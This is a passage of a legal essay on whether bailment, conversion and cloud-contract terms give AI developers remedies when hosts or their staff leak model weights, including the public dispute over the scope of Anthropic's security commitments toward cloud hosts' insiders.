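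Robert Stevens, whose article on cryptocurrency Newman and Smith cite, argues that intangibles are not physical things and so are not property. That argument applies at least as strongly to files. Michael Crawford, whom they also cite, considers conversion of intangibles unnecessary because contract already handles interference with them. His argument is persuasive for hosts, since a developer always has a contract with its host. It is less persuasive for hackers and technicians, who have no contract with the developer, although trade secret law often applies to them.

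### Three cases

The table applies each position to particular facts and shows whether the developer could probably sue for interference with its possession, leaving aside contract and trade secret claims.

| Position | A thief takes a drive with the only copy | A host locks the developer out | Someone copies the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| English law | Yes, for the drive | No | No |
| New York law | Yes | Yes, if weights are like the records in *Thyroff* | No |
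| Marinotti | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
| Title based on control | Yes | Yes, if the developer's control takes priority | Probably not |
| Newman and Smith | Yes | Only if the developer has no other access to the weights | No |
| Stevens | Yes, for the drive | No | No |

The answers for the stolen drive assume that the developer owns the drive. Even then, the amount of damages is uncertain, because the drive may be worth a hundred dollars and the weights billions. Newman and Smith find it unclear to what extent someone who interferes with a drive without damaging it must pay for lost data. If the host owns the drive, the developer may have no claim to it, and a right in the file itself would matter a great deal. In practice, a frontier developer will rarely have only one copy of the weights.

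The positions differ most clearly when a host locks a developer out of its model. In England the developer would have to rely on its contract, as Datateam did successfully. In New York it might also sue for conversion, which could help if the contract limits the host's liability. Under Newman and Smith's proposal, the developer could sue for conversion only if it had no backup elsewhere. This oddly favours less careful developers, but it is defensible because a developer with a backup still has its model and has lost only the use of some machines.

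A thief would most likely copy the weights, and none of the positions clearly gives the developer a claim for copying. The technician left the developer's copy intact and made a new one, which the technician controlled from the start. A court could extend the developer's title to every copy made from its own, but that would create the back-door intellectual property right that Newman and Smith warn against. A claim against the technician therefore has to rest mainly on trade secret law. Any claim against the host as holder of the weights depends on whether a court would impose a bailee's duty of care without first deciding that a file can be possessed.

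## Bailment and the standard of care

A bailee owes a duty of care for another person's goods because it has chosen to hold them, even if it has promised nothing. This duty would help a developer whose contract with its host barely covers security, and would help even more against a holder with whom the developer has no contract. But judges made these rules for physical goods, and almost every American court that has considered bailment after a data breach has refused to apply it.

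### How a bailment arises

People usually hand over goods in a bailment for a limited purpose, such as storage or repair. The owner keeps title, and the holder must return the goods or deal with them as the owner directs. Most bailments come with a contract, but a person who picks up a lost watch becomes a bailee without one. Henry Smith, one of the two restatement drafters, explains in *Smith on Newman on Bailments* (Smith, 2016) that a contract can create or shape a bailment but is distinct from it.

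A bailee must actually control the goods. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2024) describes a claim under Virginia law over batteries that the company Lotte kept in a warehouse. The building's owner was not a bailee because it had never controlled the batteries. For the same reason, a data centre's landlord is probably not a bailee of the weights inside it, and neither is a financing vehicle that owns the chips but has no staff on site.

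The law is less clear on how much a bailee must know about what it holds. Newman and Smith cite a Massachusetts case in which a garage took possession of a parked car but not of a bag of commercial samples in the boot, because nobody had told the garage about the bag. Yet they accept that a person can take possession of a bag and its contents without knowing what is inside. A host that did not know it was storing a frontier model would argue that it was in the same position as the garage. The developer would answer that a cloud host knows its disks hold customers' files, as a left-luggage office knows that suitcases have things in them.

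### How much care a bailee owes

English judges once set the standard of care largely by asking who benefited from the bailment. In *Coggs v Bernard* (1703), Bernard had agreed to move casks of brandy between two London cellars without pay, and carelessly spilled some of it. The court held him liable anyway, because he had taken charge of the brandy. Chief Justice Holt used the case to sort bailments into six kinds. Someone who stored goods as a favour to the owner was liable only for gross neglect, but someone who borrowed them for his own use was liable for the slightest neglect. A private agent paid to manage goods had to take reasonable care. A common carrier, who served the public, was liable for every loss except those caused by acts of God or the king's enemies.

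Modern English courts generally ask only whether the bailee took reasonable care in the circumstances, including the value of the goods, what the bailee knew about them and whether it was paid. Many American states keep a version of the older scale, which sets the level of care by who benefits. *Bailment Claims* (Ommen, 2015) gives the standard as ordinary care when both sides benefit and great care when only the bailee does. Under this scale, a paid host would owe ordinary care, while a university that received weights free of charge for its own research might owe great care.

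The law firm Offit Kurman points out, in a discussion of cyberattacks, that a bailee is not an insurer. A host with sensible defences would probably not be liable for losing weights to a top-priority operation by a leading state. What counts as sensible depends partly on what the developer has told the host. A host that knows it holds a frontier model can hardly rely on precautions suited to ordinary personal files. RAND's Level 3, at which defences should stop insiders, would be a natural benchmark.

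A bailee that departs from the agreed terms is liable for any loss to which this exposes the goods, even if it took reasonable care. In *Lilley v Doubleday* (1881), a warehouseman who had agreed to keep goods in one building put some of them in another, where they burned. He was liable even though the fire was not his fault. By analogy, a host that moved weights to a site the developer had not approved might be liable for a leak there, even if the site had good security.

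The rule on proof may help owners more than the standard of care does. In an ordinary negligence claim, the claimant must prove that the defendant was careless. In English bailment law, the owner need only prove that the bailee received the goods and failed to return them. The bailee must then prove that it took reasonable care or that any carelessness did not cause the loss. In *Houghland v Low* (1962), a coach company lost a passenger's suitcase on a journey during which the luggage was moved between coaches. The company could not explain the loss and had to pay. American courts also presume negligence once the owner has proved receipt and non-return, but they differ on whether the bailee must persuade the court that it was careful or only produce some evidence of care.

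This rule makes sense because the bailee is usually the only one who can find out what happened. It would suit weights well, since the host has the access logs, staff records and camera footage.

### What a bailee can disclaim

D'Onfro (2022), in *The New Bailments*, collected 58 cloud storage contracts and found that most disclaimed all liability for lost data. Under bailment law, the parties can adjust the duty of care by contract but cannot disclaim it entirely. D'Onfro therefore argues that, if cloud storage is a bailment, some of these clauses are unenforceable and others are enforceable only after a court has looked closely at the facts. Courts have had few chances to consider this, which D'Onfro attributes to arbitration, the decline of litigation and the dominance of contracts, among other causes.

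Even for physical goods, the law lets bailees disclaim much of their liability. The American commercial code lets a warehouse cap the damages it will pay, but the cap doesn't apply if the warehouse takes the goods for its own use. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 generally lets a business exclude liability for negligent loss of property if the term is reasonable. Under either rule, a court would probably enforce a cap negotiated between a frontier developer and a large cloud company. Bailment would then help the developer mainly where the contract didn't address liability or the host disclaimed all of it.

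Grimmelmann and Mulligan, in *Data Property*, think that the rules for data need not match those for goods. Customers can easily keep backups, so it may be reasonable to let a host disclaim more liability for deleted files than a warehouse could for lost furniture. That argument does not apply to leaks, because a backup lets a developer keep running its model but does not restore the model's secrecy.

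### Thefts by staff

In *Morris v CW Martin* (1966), Mrs Morris sent a mink stole to a furrier for cleaning. With her agreement, the furrier passed it to a specialist cleaning firm. The employee assigned to clean it stole it. The Court of Appeal held the firm liable to Mrs Morris for the theft because it had put him in charge of the fur, even though she had no contract with the firm and it had no reason to suspect him.

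Lord Justice Salmon added a limit that matters for data centres. The firm would not have been liable on this basis if the thief had been an employee with no duties towards the fur. A bailee is liable for theft by employees to whom it has delegated part of its duty of care, but not for theft by employees whose job merely gave them the opportunity. In the second case, the owner would need to show some other fault by the bailee, such as careless hiring, or rely on the bailee's failure to disprove fault.

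The cleaning firm also relied on a printed condition that excluded liability for goods belonging to customers. The court held that the firm's customer was the furrier, so the condition did not cover Mrs Morris's fur.

### Further holders

A bailee who passes goods to another holder, as the furrier did, creates a sub-bailment. The leading case on the terms of a sub-bailment is *The Pioneer Container* (1994), which the Privy Council decided on appeal from Hong Kong. Cargo owners had hired carriers and allowed them to subcontract "on any terms". The carriers passed the goods to a shipping line, whose vessel sank off Taiwan after a collision.

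Lord Goff held that the line owed the cargo owners a bailee's duties because it had voluntarily taken the goods, knowing that they belonged to someone other than the carriers. But the owners were bound by the line's terms because they had agreed in advance to whatever terms the carriers made. One term required claims to be brought in a court in Taiwan, so the owners could not sue in Hong Kong.

If the rule applied to files, a developer could sue a host its vendor chose, even without a contract with that host. But a developer that lets its vendor use any host on any terms may be bound by that host's disclaimers, so it has reason to control the vendor's choice.

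Grimmelmann and Mulligan describe a case in which there was no such rule. MegaUpload, a file-sharing service, kept its users' files on servers run by other companies, including Carpathia Hosting. In January 2012 American authorities had the servers disconnected as part of a copyright prosecution. Kyle Goodwin, a sports videographer whose hard drive crashed at about the same time, lost access to his backups. Carpathia said it could not access the files without MegaUpload's help, and MegaUpload said it could not pay to maintain the servers while its assets were frozen. Grimmelmann and Mulligan conclude that nobody had a legal obligation to restore Goodwin's access, because the law did not recognise the videos as his property. If Carpathia had been a sub-bailee of the files, Goodwin would at least have had a legal argument against Carpathia.

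### The argument that a host is a bailee

The argument has five premises:

1. Weights are the kind of thing that one person can entrust to another.
2. The developer delivers a copy to the host, which accepts it.
3. The host has exclusive possession of what it receives, while the developer remains the owner.
4. The host must eventually return the weights or deal with them as the developer directs.
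5. A leak counts as loss of, or damage to, what the developer entrusted.

If all five premises are true, the host must show that it took reasonable care. In England the argument probably fails at the first premise, because the Court of Appeal has held that nobody can possess a database. American law is more open to the argument. Federal judges in Indiana accept that data is property, and Grimmelmann and Mulligan regard cloud storage providers as bailees of their customers' data.

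The second premise is easiest to satisfy when someone hands over a physical machine. Grimmelmann and Mulligan cite an Idaho decision, *Bridge Tower Dental v. Meridian Computer Center* (2012), which applied bailment law to hold a computer service provider negligent for destroying data on a hard drive. Weights usually reach a host over a network or are created on the host's own machines during training, so the developer may never have delivered them. This probably shouldn't matter, since it would be odd if a stable owed care to a mare boarded there but not to the foal she gave birth to there.

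### Exclusive possession

The main decision in favour of bailment is *Krupa v. TIC Int'l Corp* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana. Rodney Krupa alleged that hackers had stolen his Social Security number from TIC, a benefits administrator, along with the data of some 187,340 other customers. TIC argued that the theft had not injured him. Judge Sweeney replied that nobody would question the claim if it concerned a bank robbery. He reasoned that people give firms their data on the understanding that the firms will take reasonable steps to protect it, and that the law already called this bailment. Mealey's reported in *Data Breach Suit Against Benefits Firm Survives Under Bailment Theory* (2023) that Krupa's negligence and contract claims could proceed on that theory.

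Indiana law requires the bailee to have exclusive possession. Judge Sweeney thought TIC had it because Krupa could not manipulate the data on TIC's servers. Judge Magnus-Stinson of the same court disagreed the following year in *Johnson v. Nice Pak Products, Inc*, a suit by employees whose personal details had been stolen. She dismissed their bailment claim because they had remained free to use the details themselves and to give them to "limitless others".

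In September 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana followed *Johnson* in *McLaughlin v. Taylor University* and called *Krupa* an outlier. Chief Judge Brady warned that, under *Krupa*'s reasoning, a bailment would exist whenever someone provided personal information to get a service or a job.

This reasoning suits Social Security numbers better than weights. People give their number to dozens of organisations, none of which could sensibly be its guardian, whereas a developer gives copies of its weights to only a few holders and restricts what they may do. A ruling for the developer also wouldn't turn every employer into a bailee, because the developer pays its host to store and run the weights. Still, the developer has other copies that it can use as it likes, and both judges gave that reason for dismissing the claim.

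Even the reasoning in *Krupa* may not help a developer that rents machines, because the developer can log in and change or delete its files, so the host has shared control at most. Renting machines may be more like renting a self-storage unit, where the customer keeps the key and American courts usually find no bailment. The developer has a stronger claim to a bailee's care if a cloud partner runs the model service and the developer cannot log in to the servers, because it has then given up more control.

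Newman (2024) raises a more general objection in *Getting Possessive About Data*. He agrees that files can be things and that being intangible does not prevent them from being property, but he argues that rules based on possession, including bailment, stop making sense for things that people can use without excluding each other.

This is a good reason not to hold a host responsible for losing a customer's data, which may be safe elsewhere, but a weaker reason not to hold it responsible for a leak, since leaking one copy is enough to end secrecy.

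### Return, fault and the later rulings

Other courts have rejected bailment because the company was never going to give the data back. According to Ommen, this was the only reason the court gave in *Richardson v. DSW* (2005), a case against a shoe retailer. A Minnesota federal court gave the same reason in 2014 when it dismissed bailment claims over the theft of customer data from Target. Ommen, who wants more victims of data breaches to bring these claims, replies that the definition in *Richardson* also covered property that the holder must deal with as the owner directs. Grimmelmann and Mulligan argue more simply that a cloud storage host returns data by letting the customer copy it out.

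The objection about return is the easiest to answer for weights. A developer expects its host to let it retrieve the weights and then delete the remaining copies, whereas a shopper doesn't expect a shoe shop to return a card number.

The California federal court that heard the claims over the hacking of Sony's gaming network gave a different reason in 2012. It dismissed the bailment claim partly because the customers had not alleged that Sony intentionally kept their information. The Target court also adopted this reasoning. Both courts seem to have confused bailment with conversion, since a bailee can be liable for carelessness alone, as Ommen points out.

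Law Journal Newsletters' *Yes, You Are My Data's Keeper* (2023) suggested that *Krupa* could cause a major shift if other courts followed it, but there is little sign of that so far. Mealey's *Suit Against Relocation Firm Over Data Breach Mostly Survives Dismissal Motion* (2025) describes a California case in which the judge found the bailment claim insufficiently pleaded but let the contract, privacy and negligence claims continue. Mealey's *Shoe Retailer Data Breach Plaintiffs Sufficiently Allege Standing, Judge Rules* (2026) reports that a North Carolina federal judge dismissed another bailment claim in April 2026, over a breach of an employee's email account.

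All of these claims came from individuals whose personal details had leaked. A dispute between Trinity Health, a hospital group, and its software supplier Blackbaud more closely resembles one between a developer and its host. Hackers took more than 3.2 million of Trinity's records from Blackbaud in 2020. The HIPAA Journal reports that on 31 May 2023 an Indiana federal judge let the lawsuit by Trinity and its insurer proceed. The law firm KJK describes a ruling, by the same judge on the same day, that Indiana common law imposed no duty to prevent a data breach. If both accounts concern the same case, the claims that survived probably rested mainly on Trinity's contract with Blackbaud.

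The courts in *Johnson* and *McLaughlin* later recognised a duty of care for personal data, and both let negligence claims proceed while dismissing the bailment claims. A developer could not count on the same result, because courts often leave purely financial losses between businesses to contract law. Judge Magnus-Stinson declined to apply that rule in *Johnson* partly because the case was between an employer and its employees. Bailment might help a developer avoid the rule by treating the leak as harm to its property.

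One recent proposal would apply bailment to biometric data. It responds to the 2023 breach at the genetic testing company 23andMe, in which hackers took the data of nearly seven million people, and to the company's bankruptcy, which had put that data up for auction by 2025. The argument is that a company's duty should come from having custody of the data, and that courts can refuse to enforce disclaimers that are unconscionable or contrary to public policy. Weights resemble biometric data in one important way, because a developer cannot make leaked weights secret again, just as people cannot change their genomes after a leak. But courts developed unconscionability largely to protect weaker parties from unfair bargains, so a frontier developer with its own lawyers would struggle to invoke it.

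### Whether a copied file is lost

The fifth premise is the hardest to defend for weights. Under Grimmelmann and Mulligan's theory, a person has data as long as they control at least one copy. If a host deletes a file that the customer has backed up, the customer has lost a copy but not the data. If someone copies a file and leaves the original alone, the theory creates no new liability. In their example, a customer picks up a bookshop's USB drive, copies the inventory list and puts the drive back. The bookshop has a claim under trade secret law, not under their theory. So although Grimmelmann and Mulligan describe cloud hosts as bailees more clearly than other scholars do, their theory offers little help to a developer whose weights have leaked.

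English legislation raises a similar difficulty. Under the Torts (Interference with Goods) Act 1977, a bailee is liable in conversion if it breaches its duty by allowing the "loss or destruction" of goods, but a file that has been copied is neither lost nor destroyed.

A developer could reply that a bailee must also protect goods from damage, and that the leak has damaged the weights by making them less valuable. Suppose an author leaves a sealed manuscript with a bank, and the bank carelessly lets a journalist photograph it. The author gets every page back, but it would be strange to say that the bank had kept the manuscript safe when the author left it there to keep it private. *Krupa* supports this reply, because the judge considered Krupa injured even though he still had his Social Security number after the theft. A court might still prefer to base the bank's liability on an express or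 implied promise of confidentiality rather than on bailment.

### The technician and the vendor

If a court accepts all five premises and the developer sues the host over the technician's copy, the developer must first prove that the leak came from the host. This is usually easy with a fur, because the cleaner fails to return it, but copying weights leaves the original in place, and a copy that turns up elsewhere may have come from any of several holders. The burden of proof therefore shifts only after the developer has shown where the leak came from, which may be the hardest question. Small differences planted in each holder's copy could help identify the source.

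If investigators find the technician's drive and trace it to the host, the developer can try to rely on *Morris*. The host will say that the technician was there to maintain machines and had no duties towards the files, like an employee at the cleaning firm who never handled the fur. The developer will say that maintaining the storage system is part of looking after the files on it. The developer's argument seems slightly better, because the host gave the technician a login that opened the files. But the technician had no permission to open them, so a court could find for either side.

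If *Morris* does not apply, the host must still prove that it took reasonable care. It would have to explain why a maintenance login gave access to readable weights, and why nobody noticed someone copying two terabytes to a portable drive. The host could not explain either by showing that it had vetted the technician well.

The case against the vendor is stronger because it had a complete copy on its own systems, knew what it was, and assigned the employee to work on it. The vendor's position is close to that of the cleaner in *Morris*, although the vendor's employee published the files instead of stealing them. The public posting also makes the leak easier to trace. If the vendor kept its copy with a cloud host, the developer might have a claim against that host as a sub-bailee, but the host could reply that the leak came from someone the vendor had authorised to open the files.

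### Measuring the loss

A bailee normally has to pay the value of goods it loses and the fall in value of goods it damages. In *DW Data v. Coakley* (2013), which Grimmelmann and Mulligan cite, a federal court in Illinois awarded the replacement cost of lost servers and the software on them. Under that measure, a developer would recover almost nothing for a leak, because it still has the weights and can make another copy for the price of a drive.

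The fall in the model's value is a better measure. In *McLaughlin*, the court rejected a claim that stolen personal data had lost value, because the claimants had not shown that they would ever sell it or that the theft had made it worth less in a legitimate market. A developer, by contrast, sells access to its model and can point to lost customers and lower prices. If it expected the model to earn $3 billion in profit over its remaining life, but expects only $2 billion after the vendor's employee posts the weights, its loss is $1 billion plus the cost of dealing with the leak.

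The technician's copy is harder to value. While it sits in a drawer, the developer loses no customers and may be able to recover only the cost of its investigation. If the technician sells the copy to a competitor, the loss could be large, but once the vendor's employee has made the weights public, that loss is difficult to separate from others. Grimmelmann and Mulligan suggest that in cases about data, courts should sometimes make a defendant hand over what it gained from the data. That remedy could work against the competitor but not against the host, which gained nothing from the theft.

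The host would also argue that it never accepted a risk of this size. In contract, a defendant generally pays only for the kinds of loss that both sides could have foreseen when they made the agreement. A host that knew only that it was storing a customer's data could reasonably argue that a billion-dollar loss was unforeseeable, especially if it charged an ordinary storage fee. The vendor cannot argue this, because the developer hired it specifically to work on a frontier model.

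## Cloud hosts: contracts and physical control

Cloud hosts usually set the extent of their liability by contract rather than leaving it to a court. Their standard contracts assign some of the security work to the customer and limit what the host pays if it does its own part badly. A frontier developer can negotiate better terms, but outsiders seldom see them, so the standard terms are the best public evidence of where negotiations start.

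### Who secures what

Cloud companies call the division of security work between host and client "shared responsibility". CoreWeave, which rents Nvidia chips to AI developers, describes a typical version in *What is a Shared Responsibility Model?* The client is responsible for anything within its "absolute control", including the software it runs, all client-side data, its network settings and firewalls, and the operating system on any virtual server it rents. CoreWeave is responsible for the buildings, power supply, chips, storage and network equipment, and for the software services it provides.

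Amazon, Microsoft and Google divide security responsibilities with their customers in similar ways. Amazon says it is responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer for security "in" it. Microsoft's customers are always responsible for their data, devices and accounts, and Microsoft is always responsible for the building and the physical machines. Microsoft is also responsible for the operating system if the customer buys a service that Microsoft runs. Google publishes a similar division and says it also wants to share its customers' "fate", which mostly means providing safer default settings and more advice.

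Applied to model weights, the division looks roughly like this:

| What someone has to secure | If the developer rents machines | If a cloud partner runs the model service |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, guards and power | Host | Host |
| Chips, disks and network equipment | Host | Host |
| Software that starts and repairs the machines | Host | Host |
| Operating system under the model | Usually the developer | Host |
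| Firewall settings | Developer | Host |
| Logins to the servers | Developer for its own accounts, host for its staff's | Mostly the host |
| Encryption settings and use of the keys | Developer | Depends on the contract |

This scheme doesn't clearly assign responsibility for the technician who took the weights home. The weights are client-side data, which CoreWeave calls the client's sole responsibility. But the maintenance login belonged to the host, and the developer could not have cancelled it, so the developer never had absolute control over it. The host should probably be responsible for the login, since otherwise it would have no responsibility for thefts by its own staff. The host could still argue that the developer should have encrypted the stored files.

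CoreWeave describes its shared responsibility model as a tool for communicating who does what. An engineer can use it to find out whose job it is to update a server. It doesn't specify how well anyone must do the job, so a customer that wants to sue over a leak needs a promise in the contract itself.

### What a host pays if it fails

The standard terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in force in 2025 all capped the host's liability at roughly what the customer had paid over twelve months and excluded liability for lost profits. Amazon counted only payments for the services that gave rise to the claim, and it also excluded liability for the value of the customer's content.

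These terms can limit a host's liability to a very small amount. At Amazon's list price of about 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month, storing two terabytes of weights costs about $46 a month, or $550 a year. If the weights leaked from storage and a court decided that storage was the only service involved, Amazon would owe at most about $550. A developer that also spent $5 billion a year on Amazon's chips would argue that the chips were involved too, which would raise the cap to about $5 billion if the court agreed.

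The higher cap might not help much, because the exclusions apply first. If a leak reduces what a developer expects to earn from its model, that loss counts as lost profit, so the developer could not recover it under these terms, whatever the cap. It could claim the cost of investigating the leak and perhaps of changing its systems.

Google and Microsoft lifted the liability cap where one party infringed the other's intellectual property. Microsoft also lifted it for breaches of confidentiality, except where the confidential material was customer data. A court would probably classify weights stored on Microsoft's machines as customer data. If a host's managers ordered staff to copy a customer's weights for use in a rival model, the cap would probably not protect the host. Courts in many places also refuse to enforce liability caps against deliberate wrongdoing. The outcome is less clear if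 a technician acting alone stole the weights, because the host could argue that the technician committed the infringement.

### What outsiders can learn about negotiated deals

A company that commits billions of dollars to one host will negotiate its own terms, some of which become public through securities filings. American rules require a listed company to file contracts on which its business substantially depends, though it may redact terms that are immaterial and that it treats as confidential. Reports of Anthropic's and SpaceX's recent filings cover money, capacity and dates, which are mostly what investors need to know. They don't show how well the host must guard the weights or what it would owe after a leak.

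Developers and hosts both have reasons to keep the security terms private. A list of the host's duties would show an attacker which protections the contract doesn't require, and a host that gave one developer a high liability cap would not want others to ask for the same. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a company officer reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy, but the company may redact its public risk reports to honour contractual obligations to third parties.

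For these reasons, outsiders who want to know what a host must do for a developer usually have to start with the developer's public promises and then ask whether the host's data centres could meet them. In late 2025, this led to a long argument about Anthropic.

### Habryka's argument

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, set out a security standard called ASL-3 for the company's more dangerous models. Under this standard, Anthropic would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and internal employees. The standard excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten other groups with comparable resources that can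 develop novel attacks using unknown software flaws.

The standard also required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the criteria "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment".

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise. He reasoned that a developer's weights can be no more secure than its hosts. Amazon and Google offered Claude in many regions, and Microsoft had just announced that it would too, so copies of the weights were presumably in many ordinary data centres. A senior executive at one of these companies could order the company's own espionage team to obtain them, and the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Habryka doubted that Anthropic had its own cameras in these buildings,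 or access logs that the host could not alter.

He believed that a competent team with this much access could get the weights out of a running machine without too much difficulty. Anthropic had published a paper on what data centres would need to do to prevent this, but most of its recommendations were not yet standard practice. The policy covered corporate espionage teams and made no exception for those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so he concluded that Anthropic was not complying with it.

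Habryka did not think such a theft was likely. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He complained that Anthropic had promised something it was not doing, but he did not call its choice of hosts especially reckless.

Some readers found even 6% too high, because the executives would be committing a serious crime and discovery could cost their company far more than the weights were worth. Habryka replied that large companies do sometimes take such risks, and he compared the scandal that would follow to Volkswagen's over emissions tests. How likely such an attack is remains hard to settle, but it doesn't affect the main point, because a promise to resist a certain kind of attacker applies whether or not an attack is likely.

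### Anthropic's reply and the meaning of "insider"

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under the post that the company applied its ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including cloud environments, with no exceptions for the hosts Habryka named. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships.

This left open whether the protections would work against the host's own management. Habryka asked whether Clinton was confident that no host could extract the weights, even with the support of its senior executives. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that an update of 14 May 2025 had dealt with the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope. Clinton's first reply was about the measures Anthropic applies at its hosts, but here he argued that the policy had never promised to stop this kind of attacker.

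The update changed a footnote eight days before Anthropic first applied the standard to a model. According to the version history in Anthropic (2026), the footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders as well as state-compromised ones. Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders by their access, not their skill. They have "persistent access" to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, while basic insiders have no persistent access and cannot request temporary access.

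The dispute then centred on whether someone who works for a host can be an insider. Habryka thought the word plainly meant Anthropic's employees or, at most, its contractors too. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who later led the work on version 3 of the policy, thought it included people at partner companies who had authorised access. He cited guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency that seemed to support his reading. He also said his main worry about models of that period was individual terrorists and small groups, and that theft by a host's executives added little to that worry.

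Habryka's reading fits the whole policy better. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees", and it would have been odd to demand equal protection at partners' sites while excluding the partners' own staff in a footnote. The definition gives Karnofsky some support because it depends on access to systems and does not mention who employs the person. His usage is also common enough in the security industry.

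The number of people the promise leaves out depends heavily on which reading is used. Habryka had expected 50 to 100 people to be excluded, and estimated that Karnofsky's definition would raise that to 2,000 or 3,000. Karnofsky replied that he did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and that people inside Anthropic would outnumber those who did.

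But this reply made the footnote harder to rely on. Karnofsky explained in a later comment that by "sophisticated insiders" he had meant people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that he was not sure why the footnote referred to systems instead. Many people at a host can reach the machines without permission to open the weights. If that is the meaning, most of a host's managers and technicians are not sophisticated insiders, so the footnote does not exclude them and Anthropic has promised to stop them.

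The technician with the maintenance login has standing access to systems that hold the weights but no permission to open the weights. The standard does not cover theft by this technician if the footnote is read literally and "insider" has Karnofsky's broad meaning, but it does under Karnofsky's later explanation or Habryka's reading.

Whether Anthropic was in compliance therefore depends on whether people who control the machines, but have no right to the weights, can get them out. Nobody answered this technical question in public. Karnofsky guessed that it would be quite difficult, though he said he was not confident. Another participant pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that its staff cannot log in to a customer's data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in this design. Habryka replied that people with physical access to hardware have a long record of defeating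 such protections.

He suggested three changes to the policy, in order of preference: an explicit exception for major computing providers, a different word for the people it excluded, or at least a clear definition of "insider". Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to be clearer.

Anthropic's policy does not bind Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which owe Anthropic only what their contracts and the general law require. If Anthropic promised to protect the weights from these hosts' executives, it needed either contract terms strong enough to deter them or hardware they could not get into.

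### Version 3 and the risk reports

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, found that the company had kept its existing protections but weakened its commitments about future security. Anthropic still commits unilaterally to maintaining ASL-3. It now recommends RAND's Level 4, the second-highest, for the whole industry but does not promise to reach it alone. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, kept the same wording on both points.

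The rewrite removed the lists of specific requirements that had defined ASL-3, because Anthropic had come to consider those lists too rigid. One of them included the requirement about third-party environments. The main text of version 3.0 appears to have no equivalent, and the closest thing is the duty to review major contracts. An officer who applied that duty strictly could achieve as much as the old requirement did, but outsiders have less to hold the company to.

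Anthropic recommends that developers of AI able to automate the work of top research teams protect their weights against the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies within such a regime would not need to treat each other as threats, so Google, which hosts Claude and trains rival models, could be excluded from the list of attackers if such a regime existed.

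Anthropic now describes its protections in a series of risk reports. In the first, *Risk Report* (2026), it wrote that its security programme protects ASL-3 weights against most non-state attackers, "including cybercriminal groups, hacktivists, and corporate espionage actors". It still excluded sophisticated insiders, whom it again defined by their access to systems. The appendix on weight security doesn't settle whether a host's employees count as insiders, which Habryka had asked Anthropic to clarify. The report also lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as places where customers could use Anthropic's best model at the time.

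Anthropic also listed ten notable controls, most of which seem to apply to people who gain access through Anthropic's own accounts and devices. A second employee must approve any request for access to the weights. Employees' machines run only approved software, and only company-managed devices can log in to the systems that hold weights. Staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. These are sensible defences against a dishonest employee or a stolen password, but they do much less against a host's technician, who can use the host's login or open the server cabinet.

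Some of the other controls depend on the host. Anthropic uses a policy system that the cloud host built and operates to prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside Anthropic's security perimeter. This should stop an Anthropic engineer from making a stray copy, but it is only as reliable as the people who run the cloud. Limits on how fast data can leave sensitive environments may be more useful against both outsiders and insiders, but they would not stop a technician in the room from copying the files to a drive.

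The second report came out in August. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers were still out of scope, and that Anthropic believed no frontier developer could stop them. Anthropic expected the problem to grow, partly because it was adding computing capacity from providers whose security varied in maturity. It also redacted caveats on six of its ten listed controls without identifying which ones.

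By admitting this about providers, Anthropic concedes much of Habryka's starting point. If hosts differ in how secure they are, and a developer gives them all the same weights, those weights are about as secure as they are at the weakest host. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that Anthropic was still taking only ASL-3 precautions while holding an internal model somewhat more capable than any it had released. Anthropic has at least been open about this limit. A developer that publishes no list of excluded attackers may have the same gap, and its customers would not know.

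### When nobody pays the host

A hosting contract relies on the customer continuing to pay, and if payments stop, the host may still have the customer's data. This happened to Carpathia Hosting in 2012, when the prosecution of MegaUpload stopped the payments but left Carpathia with the disks. Carpathia told a federal court in Virginia that it was keeping about 25 petabytes of data on 1,103 servers, at a cost of some $9,000 a day.

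The prosecutors had copied what they needed and no longer needed the servers. MegaUpload wanted the data for its defence but could not pay for it. Film studios objected to any transfer that would return pirated films to MegaUpload, and Kyle Goodwin, the videographer who had lost his backups, wanted his own work back. Carpathia asked the court to make someone take over the servers or pay for them, or else to let it wipe and reuse them. The judge told the parties to negotiate, but that did not resolve the matter. Carpathia disconnected the servers and put them in storage, and the company that bought Carpathia was still responsible for them in 2015.

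Leaseweb, a Dutch host that also held MegaUpload files, instead wiped 630 servers in early 2013, after keeping them for a year at its own expense. Leaseweb said nobody had asked for the data in that time, but MegaUpload's founder said his lawyers had repeatedly asked hosts to preserve it.

If a frontier developer went bankrupt, its host would face the same problem at a lower cost. Two terabytes of weights take up less than a ten-thousandth of the space that MegaUpload's files did, so the host could keep a copy for almost nothing. Securing that copy would be harder, because the engineers who managed the accounts and keys may have left, no one would be paying for monitoring, and the host would want to rent the machines to somebody else. Storing the weights on a disconnected server in a warehouse would protect them from hackers, but not from someone with access to the building.

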